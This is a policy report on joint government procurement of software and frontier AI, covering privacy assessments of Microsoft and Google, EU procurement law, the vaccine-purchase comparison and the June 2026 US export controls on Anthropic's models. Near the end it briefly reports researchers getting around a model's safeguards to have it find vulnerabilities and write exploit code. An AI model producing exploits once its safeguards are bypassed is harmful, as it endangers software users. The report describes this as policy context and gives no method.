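Holeček's letter also shows that Microsoft wanted SLM to "advise positively" in return. He wrote that Microsoft understood SLM would amend its study to reflect that Microsoft had addressed the concerns. Microsoft announced that it had completed the work before the deadline (de Ranitz, in *Microsoft Update*).

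Meeting the deadline did not settle the matter because several of Microsoft's commitments were weak. Testers can check whether Microsoft deletes data after 18 months, but a promise to "discuss" or "investigate" something requires it to do very little. The testers also considered 18 months too long. SLM would have had a stronger claim if the letter had named a retention period the testers had already accepted.

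Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) reports that SURF's overall result was two medium and nine low risks. The low ratings hold only if institutions take precautions themselves, such as blocking Copilot's access to Bing and monitoring the quality of its output. SURF advised restraint, asked members to pass on complaints about inaccurate personal data, and planned another assessment after six months. It warned that the medium risks could become high again if Microsoft did too little.

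On 27 May 2026, Microsoft reported that SLM and SURF had not changed their advice and still saw the same two medium risks (Kimmijser, in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*). Microsoft maintains that Copilot complies with the GDPR on both points and that users are responsible for checking its output. The University of Twente planned to start a pilot with 250 employees at the end of September (Kuipers, 2026, in *Eerste UT'ers mogen aan de slag met Copilot365-AI*).

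Of the four risks, accuracy is the most specific to AI and the one on which Microsoft conceded least. No developer can currently promise that a language model will stop making false statements about people, whereas a company can decide to delete data sooner. SLM also began a broader study of Copilot's effects on fundamental rights, but suspended it because the standard method was poorly suited to general-purpose AI. The Dutch approach works best where the law already sets a standard and testers know how to measure it, but many dangers of frontier models have neither a legal standard nor a known way to measure them.

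### The EU institutions' case against their own contract

The EU institutions also buy Microsoft software together, under a licensing agreement for which the European Commission is the lead buyer. In May 2021 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the regulator for those institutions, began investigating the Commission's use of Microsoft 365.

On 8 March 2024 the EDPS found that the Commission had broken the EU institutions' data protection law. The Commission had not adequately specified what data Microsoft could process and why, controlled transfers to other countries, or prevented unauthorised disclosures. The EDPS ordered the Commission to correct this. The orders did not bind Microsoft, but the Commission could comply only if Microsoft agreed to new terms. The Commission and Microsoft both challenged the decision in court.

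The Commission submitted a compliance report in December 2024 and further contract changes on 3 July 2025. Eight days later the supervisor closed the case in a letter, Wiewiórowski (2025), in *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission's use of Microsoft 365*, which lists the main changes:

- Microsoft and its subcontractors may process the Commission's data only on documented instructions and for specified purposes.
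- They may send data outside Europe only to countries named in the contract. Transfers to countries without equivalent data protection must be exceptional.
- For data processed in the European Economic Area, only EU or national law may require Microsoft to disclose it or stop Microsoft from telling the Commission about a request.

Microsoft had also finished its "EU Data Boundary", a programme to keep customers' data in Europe, though with exceptions.

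The Commission offered the improved terms to all other EU bodies that buy Microsoft 365 under the same agreement, according to the EDPS's *European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance* (2025). A small EU agency could thus get terms it had little hope of negotiating alone. It still has to assess its own use and put comparable safeguards in place. The EDPS also noted that it had examined the Commission's compliance with only some provisions of the law.

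### Why the suppliers gave way

Purchase volume explains little by itself. If Microsoft earned €500 a year from each of the 300,000 Dutch government workplaces, the total would be €150 million, little more than 0.1% of the company's 2019 revenue of about $126 billion. The government may not know how much it spends. *Frustraties in de Commissie Digitale Zaken* (Reijner, 2026) reports that members complained at a parliamentary debate on 30 September 2026 that the state lacked figures on its spending per supplier and so could not tell which suppliers it depended on.

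Legal limits on what buyers could accept probably mattered more than the buyers' size. SLM could tell Microsoft that ministries were legally unable to accept certain terms, which is more believable than a threat to leave over a preference. The Commission was already a large customer when the EDPS began its investigation in 2021, yet three years later the EDPS still found serious gaps in the Commission's arrangements with Microsoft. The buyer was the same throughout, and the contract changes that closed the case came after the EDPS issued its order. A regulator can therefore strengthen a buyer's position by barring it from accepting a bad contract, even if the buyer objects, as the Commission did.

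Published tests replaced general worries with specific faults that the testers had seen themselves and Google could hardly dispute. The testers sent Google a video of one cookie problem in January 2024, and Google changed the related cookie notice in February and again in May, two days before the report came out. Publication also alerts other customers to the faults, and a supplier that fixes them can advertise the result. Google did so in July 2026, when SLM found no known high risks in Google Cloud, provided that agencies follow SLM's recommendations. *Google Cloud confirmed to offer a safer choice for EU public sector* (Crandall and Smit, 2026) presented the finding as a reason for public bodies "across the Netherlands and beyond" to consider the product.

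The Copilot case is the best evidence for the effect of advising against a product. Private requests had produced no concrete commitments by 18 December 2024, and Holeček's dated letter came after the risks and the advice were published together. The effect of the advice therefore cannot be separated from that of publishing the risks. The advice was also more credible than a threat to drop Office would have been, because agencies had been managing without Copilot. Many ministries may likewise be able to do without frontier AI today, but probably not for long. A coalition would find it easier to insist on testing before its members depend on a model.

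But SLM's advice does not bind agencies. One public body knew about the Copilot study and experimented with Copilot anyway, according to its entry in the government's algorithm register on Overheid.nl. Alternatives are also weak. In June 2026 the Dutch benefits agency UWV stopped using Mistral's assistant and continued its Copilot pilot (Monterie, 2026, *UWV kan door met Microsoft Copilot, na stopzetten Mistral*). The government is developing its own chat tool, Vlam, as an alternative to commercial AI, and expected to launch it broadly in the second half of the year (Monterie, 2026, *Vlam in de ai-pan bij rijksambtenaren*).

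The method has worked on various kinds of suppliers. Amazon's cloud business dealt with seven high risks after talks with SLM, according to Privacy Company's *New DPIA and DTIA on AWS for the Dutch government* (2023). In July 2026 SURF found 14 high risks in personnel software from the Dutch company AFAS, which promised fixes by the end of the year, as Dutch IT Channel's *AFAS past HRM-software aan na kritisch privacyonderzoek SURF* reports. SURF will check the fixes in early 2027. All these suppliers faced the same privacy law. A coalition asking for AI safety tests could publish findings and advise against buying, but in most cases it could not say that the law forbids its members to use an untested model. The members would have to commit to not using one themselves, for example through a binding agreement.

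### Customers who benefited without negotiating

Microsoft made the technical changes from the 2019 Office deal for all enterprise customers worldwide, but the contract terms at first applied only to the Dutch central government. Privacy Company advised other organisations to seek similar guarantees, preferably through a professional association, and to mention the EDPS's separate inquiry into Microsoft's contracts with EU institutions.

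On 18 November 2019 Microsoft announced that it would offer contractual changes developed with the Dutch ministry to all its commercial customers, public and private (Microsoft's *Introducing more privacy transparency for our commercial cloud customers* (2019)). The new terms took effect worldwide in January 2020. The timing suggests that the Dutch deal was not the only cause, since the EDPS had reported "serious concerns" about Microsoft's contracts in late October (Agence Europe's *EDPS welcomes update of Microsoft's privacy policy*). SLM seems to have supplied much of the content of the new terms, while the EDPS added pressure to apply them widely.

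Microsoft also said that its Copilot measures would benefit all commercial customers. In February 2025 it added several improvements from the EU institutions' terms to its public contract, but reserved the strictest clauses on purposes, transfers and disclosure for EU bodies, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

A supplier has good reasons to extend such changes to other customers. Maintaining a separate version of Office for one country is expensive, and Microsoft could boast in 2019 that no other major cloud provider offered comparable terms. If AI suppliers also extended the terms a coalition won to everyone, this would encourage governments to free-ride instead of joining. The Dutch government paid for studies whose results customers around the world could use, presumably because it needed the studies anyway.

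### Contracts and foreign law

No contract can stop an American company from obeying American law, and the CLOUD Act lets US authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad. On 10 June 2025, Anton Carniaux, the legal director of Microsoft France, testified under oath to the French Senate. Asked whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French permission, he answered, "No, I cannot guarantee it." The EDPS closed its case against the Commission a month later.

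PPC Land calls the outcome "regulatory theater", but Andreea Lisievici Nevin, a privacy expert it quotes, considers the closure pragmatic. The EDPS could otherwise have had to declare that EU institutions may not use American providers at all. The objection is correct about US court orders, but the other terms still have value. No American law requires Microsoft to use civil servants' data for market research or to keep it for years, so a contract can prevent both. If Microsoft collects and keeps less data, there is also less for a court to demand.

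Encryption can protect data where a contract cannot. The Dutch study of Google Workspace recommended that agencies encrypt sensitive video calls with keys that Google does not hold. This is much harder with an AI assistant, which normally needs unencrypted text to work with. A ministry with very sensitive files may need a model that runs on its own computers.

Foreign law can also change after the buyer has approved a product. The Dutch clearance of Google Cloud depends on an agreement that allows personal data to flow between the EU and the US. Techzine reports that the agreement is now uncertain because the US Supreme Court has rejected the independence of the American agency that oversees it. A promise of uninterrupted AI service would face a similar risk.

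### The GovAI Coalition in the United States

American cities have tried a looser form of cooperation. San José and several other local governments founded the GovAI Coalition in October 2023. By December 2024 it had more than 300 members, from small towns to federal agencies, according to *The Power of the Collective Purse* (Sharma and Adler, 2024). Members write shared policies and contract language that any government can use, but they do not buy together, so the coalition is at the least binding end of joint purchasing.

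The coalition's best-known document is the AI FactSheet, a form on which vendors describe their systems, including the training data and how they update the model. The coalition keeps completed forms in a shared registry, so vendors do not have to answer the same questions for every city, and a small town can read the answers a larger one obtained. Vendors may attend the coalition's open meetings and comment on proposed requirements, but they may not advertise there.

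The evidence that asking as a group works is thin but encouraging. Sharma and Adler report that members struggled to get vendors to fill in the form when each asked alone, and had more success together. They do not say how many vendors complied or whether any changed a product. They note that state and local governments spent about $1.3 trillion on procurement in 2019, more than twice the federal total, but only a small part of that can have gone to AI. They also doubt that the largest AI companies would accept requirements those companies considered strict or expensive.

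Filling in a form takes a vendor little effort, so agreeing to do it is weak evidence that the vendor would let outsiders test a model. The FactSheet also relies on the vendor's own description, whereas SLM and SURF have found faults that suppliers had not mentioned or had promised to fix. The American coalition could rely less on vendors' descriptions by paying for independent tests of a few widely used products and adding the results to its registry.

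## Which legal instruments could carry a joint AI contract

European governments could buy AI together under existing laws, although none was written for a product that changes every few months. The times in this table are rough estimates and run from the first plan to a signed contract.

| Instrument | Who signs | Who may take part | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint tender by national authorities | The authorities, or one of them for the rest | Public bodies in the European Economic Area | 12–18 months |
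| Central purchasing body | That body | Public bodies covered by its tender | Weeks under an existing contract, otherwise about a year |
| Purchase with the European Commission | The Commission, with or for the members | EU governments, and some neighbours if a treaty allows it | 12–18 months |
| Health joint procurement agreement | The Commission and the members | EU governments and some neighbours | Two months to several years |
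| NATO's procurement agency | The agency | NATO members, and partners by agreement | Six months to two years |

### Joint tenders by national authorities

Directive 2014/24/EU, the EU's general purchasing law, requires public bodies to advertise larger contracts across the EU. For supplies and services the threshold is €140,000, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Single Market*, so almost any joint AI contract would exceed it.

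Article 38 of the directive lets several authorities run a purchase together, and Article 39 lets them do so across borders. They first have to agree on who does what and which country's law applies. Hospital buyers in Denmark, Norway and Iceland have held joint tenders for medicines since 2019.

Article 37 covers central purchasing bodies, which buy for other authorities. A ministry that orders under such a body's contract doesn't have to run its own tender, and governments can't forbid their authorities from using a body in another member state. Six governments could therefore ask a Danish body, for example, to buy for all of them without involving the Commission. This is probably the easiest way for a small coalition to start. But a losing bidder can sue in the body's home country, which normally prevents the body from signing the contract until the first ruling.

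Both routes would probably end in a framework contract, which can normally last up to four years. The tender notice has to identify the authorities that may place orders and state a maximum value. A government that waits to see how the talks go can join later only if the notice already covers it. The organisers could list every plausible member, but a long list of governments that haven't committed to buy would do little to impress suppliers, as happened with the non-binding gas requests.

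### The Commission as buyer

Under Article 168 of the EU's Financial Regulation, the Commission can buy jointly with national authorities, or on their behalf if they give it a mandate. The Commission's own procedural rules normally apply. A losing bidder who wants to challenge the award must sue in the EU's General Court, and the lawsuit doesn't automatically stop the contract from being signed.

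The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (3 June 2026) would make joint purchasing easier. The Commission could set up framework contracts that national authorities use to buy cloud services, software and AI systems, or it could buy these products itself and resell them. It would first need an agreement with at least two member states. Buyers would pay fees to cover the Commission's costs.

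A steering committee with one representative from each participating state would approve the general direction of each purchase, and the Commission would choose the procedure and the winner. Participating states would have less control than they had over vaccine purchases, where the steering board approved every contract, so they would have to agree on the required safety terms before the Commission launched a tender.

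An authority could take part even if its national government stayed out. Authorities that join late could enter only a dynamic purchasing system, a standing list open to every qualified supplier, and together they could add at most 50% to the planned quantities. The proposal also provides for expelling an authority that breaks its obligations, whereas the vaccine agreement had no such penalty for breaking its ban on separate talks. Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* calls the Commission's new role "rather unique" and questions whether one framework contract can suit such different projects.

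The same proposal would favour European suppliers, which could conflict with getting safety terms from American ones. Buyers of innovative AI would have to give credit for contributions to European industry, up to a suggested 15 points out of 120. Eubelius notes that these points could decide a close contest, although they aren't supposed to. Member states would also aim to award a quarter of their cloud and AI purchases to innovative small and medium-sized companies, which is hard to reconcile with a very large order from one frontier developer.

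Cloud services for public bodies would need at least the lowest of four "assurance levels", and sensitive work such as policing would need a higher one. The top level rules out interference from any non-EU country. These rules would probably affect models that run in a supplier's cloud. American developers might meet some of the levels through European partners. Quartz (2026) reports that the Commission has already chosen S3NS, a joint venture of Google and the French company Thales, as one of four cloud suppliers to EU institutions.

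As of early December 2026, the proposal appears still to be under negotiation between the European Parliament and the member states.

### Health and defence routes

The health joint procurement agreement covers goods and services for serious cross-border health threats. Governments could plausibly use it to buy a model that analyses disease outbreaks, but probably not a tax office's chat assistant. Its speed has varied widely. The agreement dates from 2014 and the first contracts for pandemic flu vaccines came only in 2019, but in spring 2020 the Commission and its partners used it to buy protective equipment within about two months.

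Defence ministries can use a separate law, Directive 2009/81/EC, for military and sensitive purchases. It lets them negotiate with bidders without giving a special reason, and framework contracts can last seven years. The Commission proposed simplifying the directive, and that proposal was still under negotiation in February 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

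The NATO Support and Procurement Agency buys for groups of allies under its own rules, which EU procurement law allows. Britain, Canada and Norway could join EU countries in the agency's purchases as full members, and Japan could join through a partner arrangement. NATO can buy AI quickly. In 2025 another of its agencies acquired a military AI system from the American company Palantir in about six months. But the United States is also a NATO member and could try to obstruct a scheme meant to put pressure on American companies. A defence contract would also not serve hospitals and schools.

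### Which safety terms a tender may include

Directive 2014/24/EU requires the conditions in a tender to be linked to the subject matter of the contract, meaning the goods or services the authority is buying. An authority can therefore reward a better product, but it can't use the contract to reform the supplier's business as a whole.

A 2003 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice limits what public buyers can reward when they score bids. Austrian federal offices needed about 22.5 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, and gave 45% of the points for renewable power that bidders could supply beyond that amount. The court accepted that a buyer may give renewable energy that much weight, but rejected this criterion because the extra power would go to other customers and the buyer could not verify the bidders' figures.

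However, buyers can consider how a supplier makes a product. In a 2012 case about coffee for a Dutch province, the court allowed points for fair-trade origin, even though this doesn't affect the coffee itself. But it found the province's requirement that suppliers show they were socially responsible in general too vague. The 2014 directive accordingly allows criteria about the production process, while its preamble rules out demands about general company policy.

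No court appears to have applied these principles to AI safety terms. The likely results are as follows:

| Safety term | Link to what the coalition buys | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of each version before members use it | Direct | Passes |
| Notice before the supplier changes or withdraws the model | Direct | Passes |
| Reports of incidents at other customers using the same model | Members could suffer the same fault | Passes |
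| Protection of the model's weights against theft | Thieves could study them to attack members' systems | Probably passes |
| Tests before public release of a model that members will use | Part of producing the model, but also affects other customers | Probably passes |
| Tests of whether that model could help amateurs make weapons | The danger comes mainly from other customers | Doubtful |
| Tests of models that the developer uses only internally | Members do not buy them | Probably fails |
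| A company-wide safety policy or limits on training | General company policy | Fails |

The doubtful case matters because misuse by strangers is one of the main reasons to test frontier models. A coalition could argue that strong safeguards are part of a model's quality, whoever uses it. It would be legally safer to ask for evidence the developer must already produce under the EU's AI Act. For models it isn't buying, the coalition would need a voluntary agreement or a new law.

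The effect of a testing-access term also depends on whether the tender scores it or requires it. If access only earns points, a developer can refuse it and make up the lost points with a lower price, whereas if access is a minimum requirement, a bidder that refuses is disqualified. The buyer is not allowed to negotiate away minimum requirements once the tender has begun, which helps a coalition hold firm but means starting again if every developer refuses.

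Equal treatment limits how the coalition deals with individual companies. If one developer persuades the negotiators that three weeks of testing are enough, the others must be allowed to bid on the same basis. A testing institute that already works with one bidder would have to share with the others any information that gives that bidder an advantage. The coalition shouldn't award points for existing testing agreements, because a newcomer could offer equally good access without one.

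### New models and new terms after signature

The main limit on a long AI contract is the rule against substantial changes. The buyer generally has to hold a new tender if the changed terms would have attracted other bidders or produced a different winner in the original one. Replacing a chatbot with an agent that manages a ministry's accounts might well be such a change.

The directive allows changes of any value if the original contract provides for them in clear, precise terms and they don't alter the contract's overall nature. A coalition could therefore buy access to a developer's successive general-purpose models instead of one named model. The contract would specify when the developer may substitute a new version, how the price may change and which tests must be run before the substitution. A clause letting the parties "agree on suitable safety measures" later would be too vague.

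Unforeseen events can justify further changes, each worth up to half the original price. A newly discovered type of attack might qualify, but a buyer could hardly argue in 2027 that better models were unforeseen.

### Negotiating with a single developer

A coalition might prefer to skip the tender and negotiate with one company, as the EU did with each vaccine maker. Ordinary procurement law allows this if only that company can supply the product and no reasonable alternative exists, or if the need is extremely urgent and the buyer couldn't have foreseen it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell strong models, so the first ground would be hard to prove for office work. It might hold for a specialised task in which one model is far ahead, such as finding software vulnerabilities.

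Buyers can't use their dependence on one supplier to justify skipping a tender if they created that dependence themselves. In January 2025 the Court of Justice applied this principle to the Czech tax administration, which had awarded IBM a maintenance contract without a tender because IBM held the rights to the software. Ministries that build all their tools around one model could face the same objection if they try to renew the contract without a tender.

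### World trade commitments

The EU, the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Norway all belong to the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement. Members must open the contracts it covers to one another's suppliers on equal terms, so American developers can usually compete equally with Mistral. China isn't a member, so a European buyer may exclude Chinese developers. Only the EU, not its member countries, may pass general laws on bidders from outside the EU, as the European Commission explained in a July 2026 draft of its procurement reform.

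Safety tests that apply equally to every bidder should cause little trouble under the agreement. Demands for local investment are riskier, since the agreement bans making a covered contract conditional on such investment. A coalition could require secure hosting in Europe if its data needed that protection, but it probably couldn't require the winner to build a research laboratory there. The agreement has exceptions for national security and for public order and safety. The European Commission relies on the public order and safety exception to justify its proposed cloud rules.

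### How allies outside the EU could take part

Norway is the easiest case because it applies Directive 2014/24/EU through the European Economic Area, so its authorities can join a cross-border tender. It can currently join a purchase run by the Commission only if a treaty provides for it. The Cloud and AI Development Act would let the steering committee admit authorities from Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Switzerland and EU candidate countries without such a treaty. This exemption would not cover Britain, Canada or Japan.

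These three could sign parallel contracts. Each government would run its own tender with the same required terms, and all would agree not to sign before a set date. They could do this soon and without new law, but they would lose the single signature that makes a joint order hard to split. A developer might still settle with Canada first and use that contract as its benchmark.

A treaty would bind the governments more tightly. The EU procurement directive doesn't apply where an agreement between member states and outside countries sets its own purchasing rules for a joint project, and the WTO's procurement agreement has a similar exception. A group including Japan and Canada could therefore create a common buyer with its own rules on testing and confidentiality. Negotiating and ratifying the treaty could easily take two years or more. The governments would also have to show that they were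 carrying out a real joint project, and several ministries buying ordinary chatbot licences might not qualify.

### Whether competition law gets in the way

EU competition law forbids agreements between businesses that restrict competition, including some agreements among buyers. It generally does not apply to public authorities that buy for public tasks. Medical suppliers in Spain complained that public health bodies abused their buying power by paying very late, but in 2006 the Court of Justice held that these bodies were not acting as businesses when they bought supplies for a free public health service.

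Ministries, police forces and schools should therefore be able to negotiate together. State-owned energy companies and hospitals that compete for paying patients are different because they sell services on a market. Under the Commission's guidelines, joint purchasing by such businesses is unlikely to cause competition problems if their combined share is no more than 15% of both the market where they buy and the market where they sell. The new cloud and AI proposal leaves competition law unchanged. A coalition could keep these businesses out of the negotiations and let them order separately.

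### The pending reform of EU procurement law

On 9 September 2026 the European Commission proposed a Public Procurement Act, which would replace Directive 2014/24/EU and two related directives with a single regulation. According to its *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act*, buyers could negotiate in every procedure, whereas today they need a reason, such as requiring an innovative solution. They would also have to consider risks such as cyber-attacks, espionage and overreliance on foreign suppliers, and could exclude bidders or end contracts because of them. That would strengthen the case for security terms, although the subject-matter rule would remain.

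Under the proposed rule described in Loyens & Loeff's *From three Directives to one Regulation*, contract changes worth up to 15% of the original value would no longer need a new tender. The existing rule for small changes applies only below the EU-wide tender threshold, so it is almost useless for large contracts. On a €600 million AI contract, the proposed rule would allow up to €90 million of changes.

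A new innovation procedure would combine testing and buying. An earlier draft allowed up to two years of testing, according to Clifford Chance's *EU Public Procurement Reform* (2026). Developers would replace the model several times in that period, so the procedure seems better suited to custom tools than to general access.

Ministers debated the proposal on 3 December, according to the Council of the European Union's *Competitiveness Council (Internal market and industry)* (2026). The European Parliament's *Public Procurement Act* (2026) reports that the EU institutions hope to finish negotiations in the last quarter of 2027. The new rules would apply only two years after they enter into force, so a coalition that wants a contract before about 2030 has to plan under the present law.

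### Six states and the Commission buy model access

Suppose six EU governments and the Commission want three years of access to frontier models. They place €200 million of firm orders under a contract capped at €600 million. The Cloud and AI Development Act isn't law yet, so they use joint procurement under Article 168.

| Months | Step | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Agree on minimum safety terms, firm orders and shares; sign the joint procurement agreement | All six governments and the Commission |
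| 3–5 | Consult developers openly and have testers check that the terms are workable | Steering group |
| 6 | Publish the notice, naming every buyer and the maximum value | Steering group, then the Commission |
| 7–8 | Receive applications and choose qualified developers | Evaluation committee |
| 9–12 | Receive first tenders, negotiate and invite final ones | Steering group, before the final invitation |
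| 13–14 | Score the tenders, announce the winners and observe the waiting period | Commission, with the steering group's consent |
| 15 | Sign the framework contracts and place the firm orders | Commission and national budget authorities |

The law sets only a small part of this timetable: about a month for applications, about a month for first tenders, and ten days between award and signature. Most of the rest depends on how quickly the governments agree. A standing agreement under the new Act might save two or three months at the start, but a court order suspending the award could add several months at the end.

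The coalition should probably choose two developers, so that members can move their orders if one breaks its safety duties. The coalition would split the €200 million between them in advance, so that each has firm orders to lose. The contracts would cover successive models.

If no developer accepts the required tests, the coalition can end the procedure without buying anything. The members would then have spent about a year on it, and those whose contracts were about to expire would be under pressure to renew alone. Before publishing the notice, each government would need to extend its current access until at least month 18, preferably with a right to cancel early.

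Britain could publish the same minimum terms in month 6 and run its own tender alongside the coalition's. Its testers could share their work with the coalition's testers if both tenders allowed it from the start and the bidders agreed.

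## How frontier AI differs from vaccines as a thing to buy

The EU's COVID-19 vaccine contracts are the best-documented case of governments jointly buying an unfinished product. But vaccine makers depended on governments in ways that AI developers do not, and they could not disable doses they had already delivered, whereas an AI developer can cut off access to a model it hosts. The table compares the two markets on the features that matter most for bargaining power.

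| Feature | COVID-19 vaccines, 2020–2021 | Frontier AI, late 2026 | A coalition's bargaining power over AI, compared with vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money before launch | Governments paid part of the cost | Investors and private customers pay | Lower |
| Governments' share of sales | Almost all | Small | Lower |
| What is scarce | Doses, for about a year | Computing capacity | About the same |
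| Suppliers and substitutes | Eight manufacturers under EU contract | Three leading developers, plus downloadable models some months behind | Higher for routine work, lower where only the best model will do |
| Regulator's approval before use | Required | No general requirement | Lower |
| Replacement | Adapted vaccines after a year or more | New versions every few months | Higher |
| Form of delivery | Doses that the buyer keeps | A service that either side can stop | Higher for enforcing terms, lower for security of supply |
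| Who bears the harm | Mostly people who took the vaccine | Also people who never used the model | Lower |
| Supplier's home government | Factories in many countries, including EU members | Nearly all leading developers are American | Much lower |

### What vaccine makers needed from governments

In 2020 governments were almost the only customers for COVID-19 vaccines, so a company that turned down the EU had few other customers besides governments elsewhere. Governments also helped pay to develop the vaccines. Frontier AI developers train their models with money from investors and private customers, and will probably finish their next models whether or not a coalition orders them. Even if a coalition spent $1 billion a year with Anthropic, that would be about 1.5% of the company's sales.

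When the EU bought vaccines, the European Medicines Agency judged whether each one was safe enough to use, so the Commission could concentrate on negotiating price, volume and liability. The agency's approval also gave the contracts a clear test of success. An AI coalition has to bargain for the tests themselves, agree on a pass mark and decide who judges the results. A developer that rejects the pass mark can still sell to everyone else, whereas a vaccine maker without approval had almost no market in Europe.

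A frontier model can hurt people who never use it, whereas the people most at risk from a faulty vaccine were those who took it, and they lived in the countries that bought it. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that in a test by the research group Epoch AI, a Chinese model called GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that had not yet reached users. The victims of such attacks could live anywhere, so much of the benefit of safer models goes to countries outside the coalition, which gives members less reason to pay for safety. The risk of attacks also gives the developer's own government a security reason to control who uses a model, which it never had with vaccines.

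### Paying for a service instead of a delivery

Some differences favour an AI coalition. The EU paid vaccine makers large sums in advance and had limited leverage when doses came late. A ministry that pays for AI by the month can cut its spending as soon as a developer breaks a promise, if it has another model to use.

Developers replace frontier models often, which also helps governments bargain. Anthropic released Fable 5, then its best public model, on 9 June 2026, and by 11 November it had released two successors, Fable 5.1 and 5.2. A developer that denied testers access to one model would be asking the same governments to buy the next one within months, whereas the EU had far fewer chances to renegotiate with AstraZeneca.

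Breaches are harder to notice with a service, though. AstraZeneca's missing doses were easy to count, but a developer short of computing capacity could slow its replies or quietly send some requests to a smaller model, and customers might take months to find out. Suppliers also ration openly. In early July 2026, Anthropic let subscribers on several plans use at most half their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and after 7 July they needed separate credits to use it. A coalition would have to specify speeds, volumes and model versions in its contract and measure them itself.

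### Pressures common to both markets

Governments bought vaccines together because there were few suppliers and buyers felt rushed, and both pressures exist for AI as well. Interconnects AI, a newsletter on open models, counts four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can reach only through the developer or its partners. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as good at hacking as its own within six to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards, which left little time to fix vulnerable software.

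Buyers of vaccines and frontier AI both sign contracts without being sure how good the product will be. The EU dealt with this by backing eight vaccines, and an AI coalition could also divide its orders among developers. The risk of paying for nothing is smaller with AI, because a disappointing model is usually still usable, while a vaccine that fails its trials is worthless.

Governments also fear being last in line. In 2020 that fear helped push EU members to buy vaccines together. With AI, it could lead governments to join a coalition or make a private deal with a developer, depending on which offers earlier access.

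### The restrictions of June 2026

The largest difference is that one government can stop nearly all the leading developers from serving foreign customers. The United States did this to Anthropic in June 2026, less than two weeks after the company widened foreign access.

Since April, Anthropic had given about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. On 2 June it announced about 150 more. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) puts them in "more than 15 countries", while Winter-Levy counts fifteen partner countries. The countries include Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, according to a Financial Times report cited in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements to gain access.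 Also on 2 June, President Trump issued an executive order on voluntary government testing of advanced models before release.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

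The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* describes the order as, by several accounts, the first export control aimed at specific AI models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic would need a licence to export or re-export the two models or transfer them within the United States. An administration official told Axios that the government had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security apparatus.

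The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, for one of them, to write code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic called the finding minor. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's tests later confirmed that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. The company nevertheless trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases.

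OpenAI faced restrictions two weeks after Anthropic. It announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, but at the US government's request it offered the model only to a small group at first. Stan's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (2026) reports that the government approved each of about 20 partners by name. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objects that this process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and "global partners".

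The restrictions did not last long. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. At the time, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to its other partners, including foreign ones. After further testing, the Commerce Department cleared GPT-5.6 in early July for a public launch on the 9th.

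### What Washington obtained without buying anything

The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised designated US government partners expanded early access to new models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. It also promised to assign staff to work with their evaluators, provide computing power for their tests and tell them about significant ways around its safeguards.

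These are much the same testing terms that a coalition would want. The export controls may not fully explain them, because some continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation and Anthropic favours government testing. It has also called for a law that would let the government block unsafe releases. Still, the power to stop sales abroad seems to have secured in under three weeks terms that a group of customers might need a year or more to negotiate.

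The episode also showed that getting access to test a model and keeping it available to users are separate problems. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, but British users lost the model along with everyone else.

### What a purchase contract could have done

If a coalition had signed a contract for Fable 5 on the day of its release, the contract could not have kept the model running. A European court could have ordered delivery, as the Brussels court did with AstraZeneca, but Anthropic could not lawfully supply foreign customers. Contracts commonly excuse a supplier from obligations that its own government forbids it to meet.

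A contract could have limited the damage. It could have let members stop paying at once and required Anthropic to move their systems to an older model that the order did not cover. It could also have required the company to apply immediately for a licence covering the coalition's users. A list of vetted users on secure systems would not have satisfied an order that covered every foreign national, but it might have helped those users regain access sooner, since the government restored Mythos 5 and first released GPT-5.6 to organisations it had approved.

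Testing rights might have helped in a different way. The government's letter gave Anthropic no specific details of its concern, and allied governments presumably knew even less. With testing rights, they could have had their own testers examine the model, judged how serious the flaw was, and taken the evidence to Washington.

But such talks would take place between governments, and the supplier cannot guarantee their outcome. Leicht argues that the administration acted for domestic cybersecurity reasons and did not seriously consider the effects on allies. If that is right, a larger foreign order would have made little difference unless someone in Washington had a duty to take it into account. Governments could create such a duty by agreement, for example by promising to consult allies before any restriction. The purchase contract could then include a clause on continued access that sets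 out what the supplier must do if the consultation fails.

Export controls on vaccines worked differently from those on frontier AI. The EU's 2021 authorisation scheme could stop a vaccine shipment from leaving, but it could not affect doses already delivered abroad.

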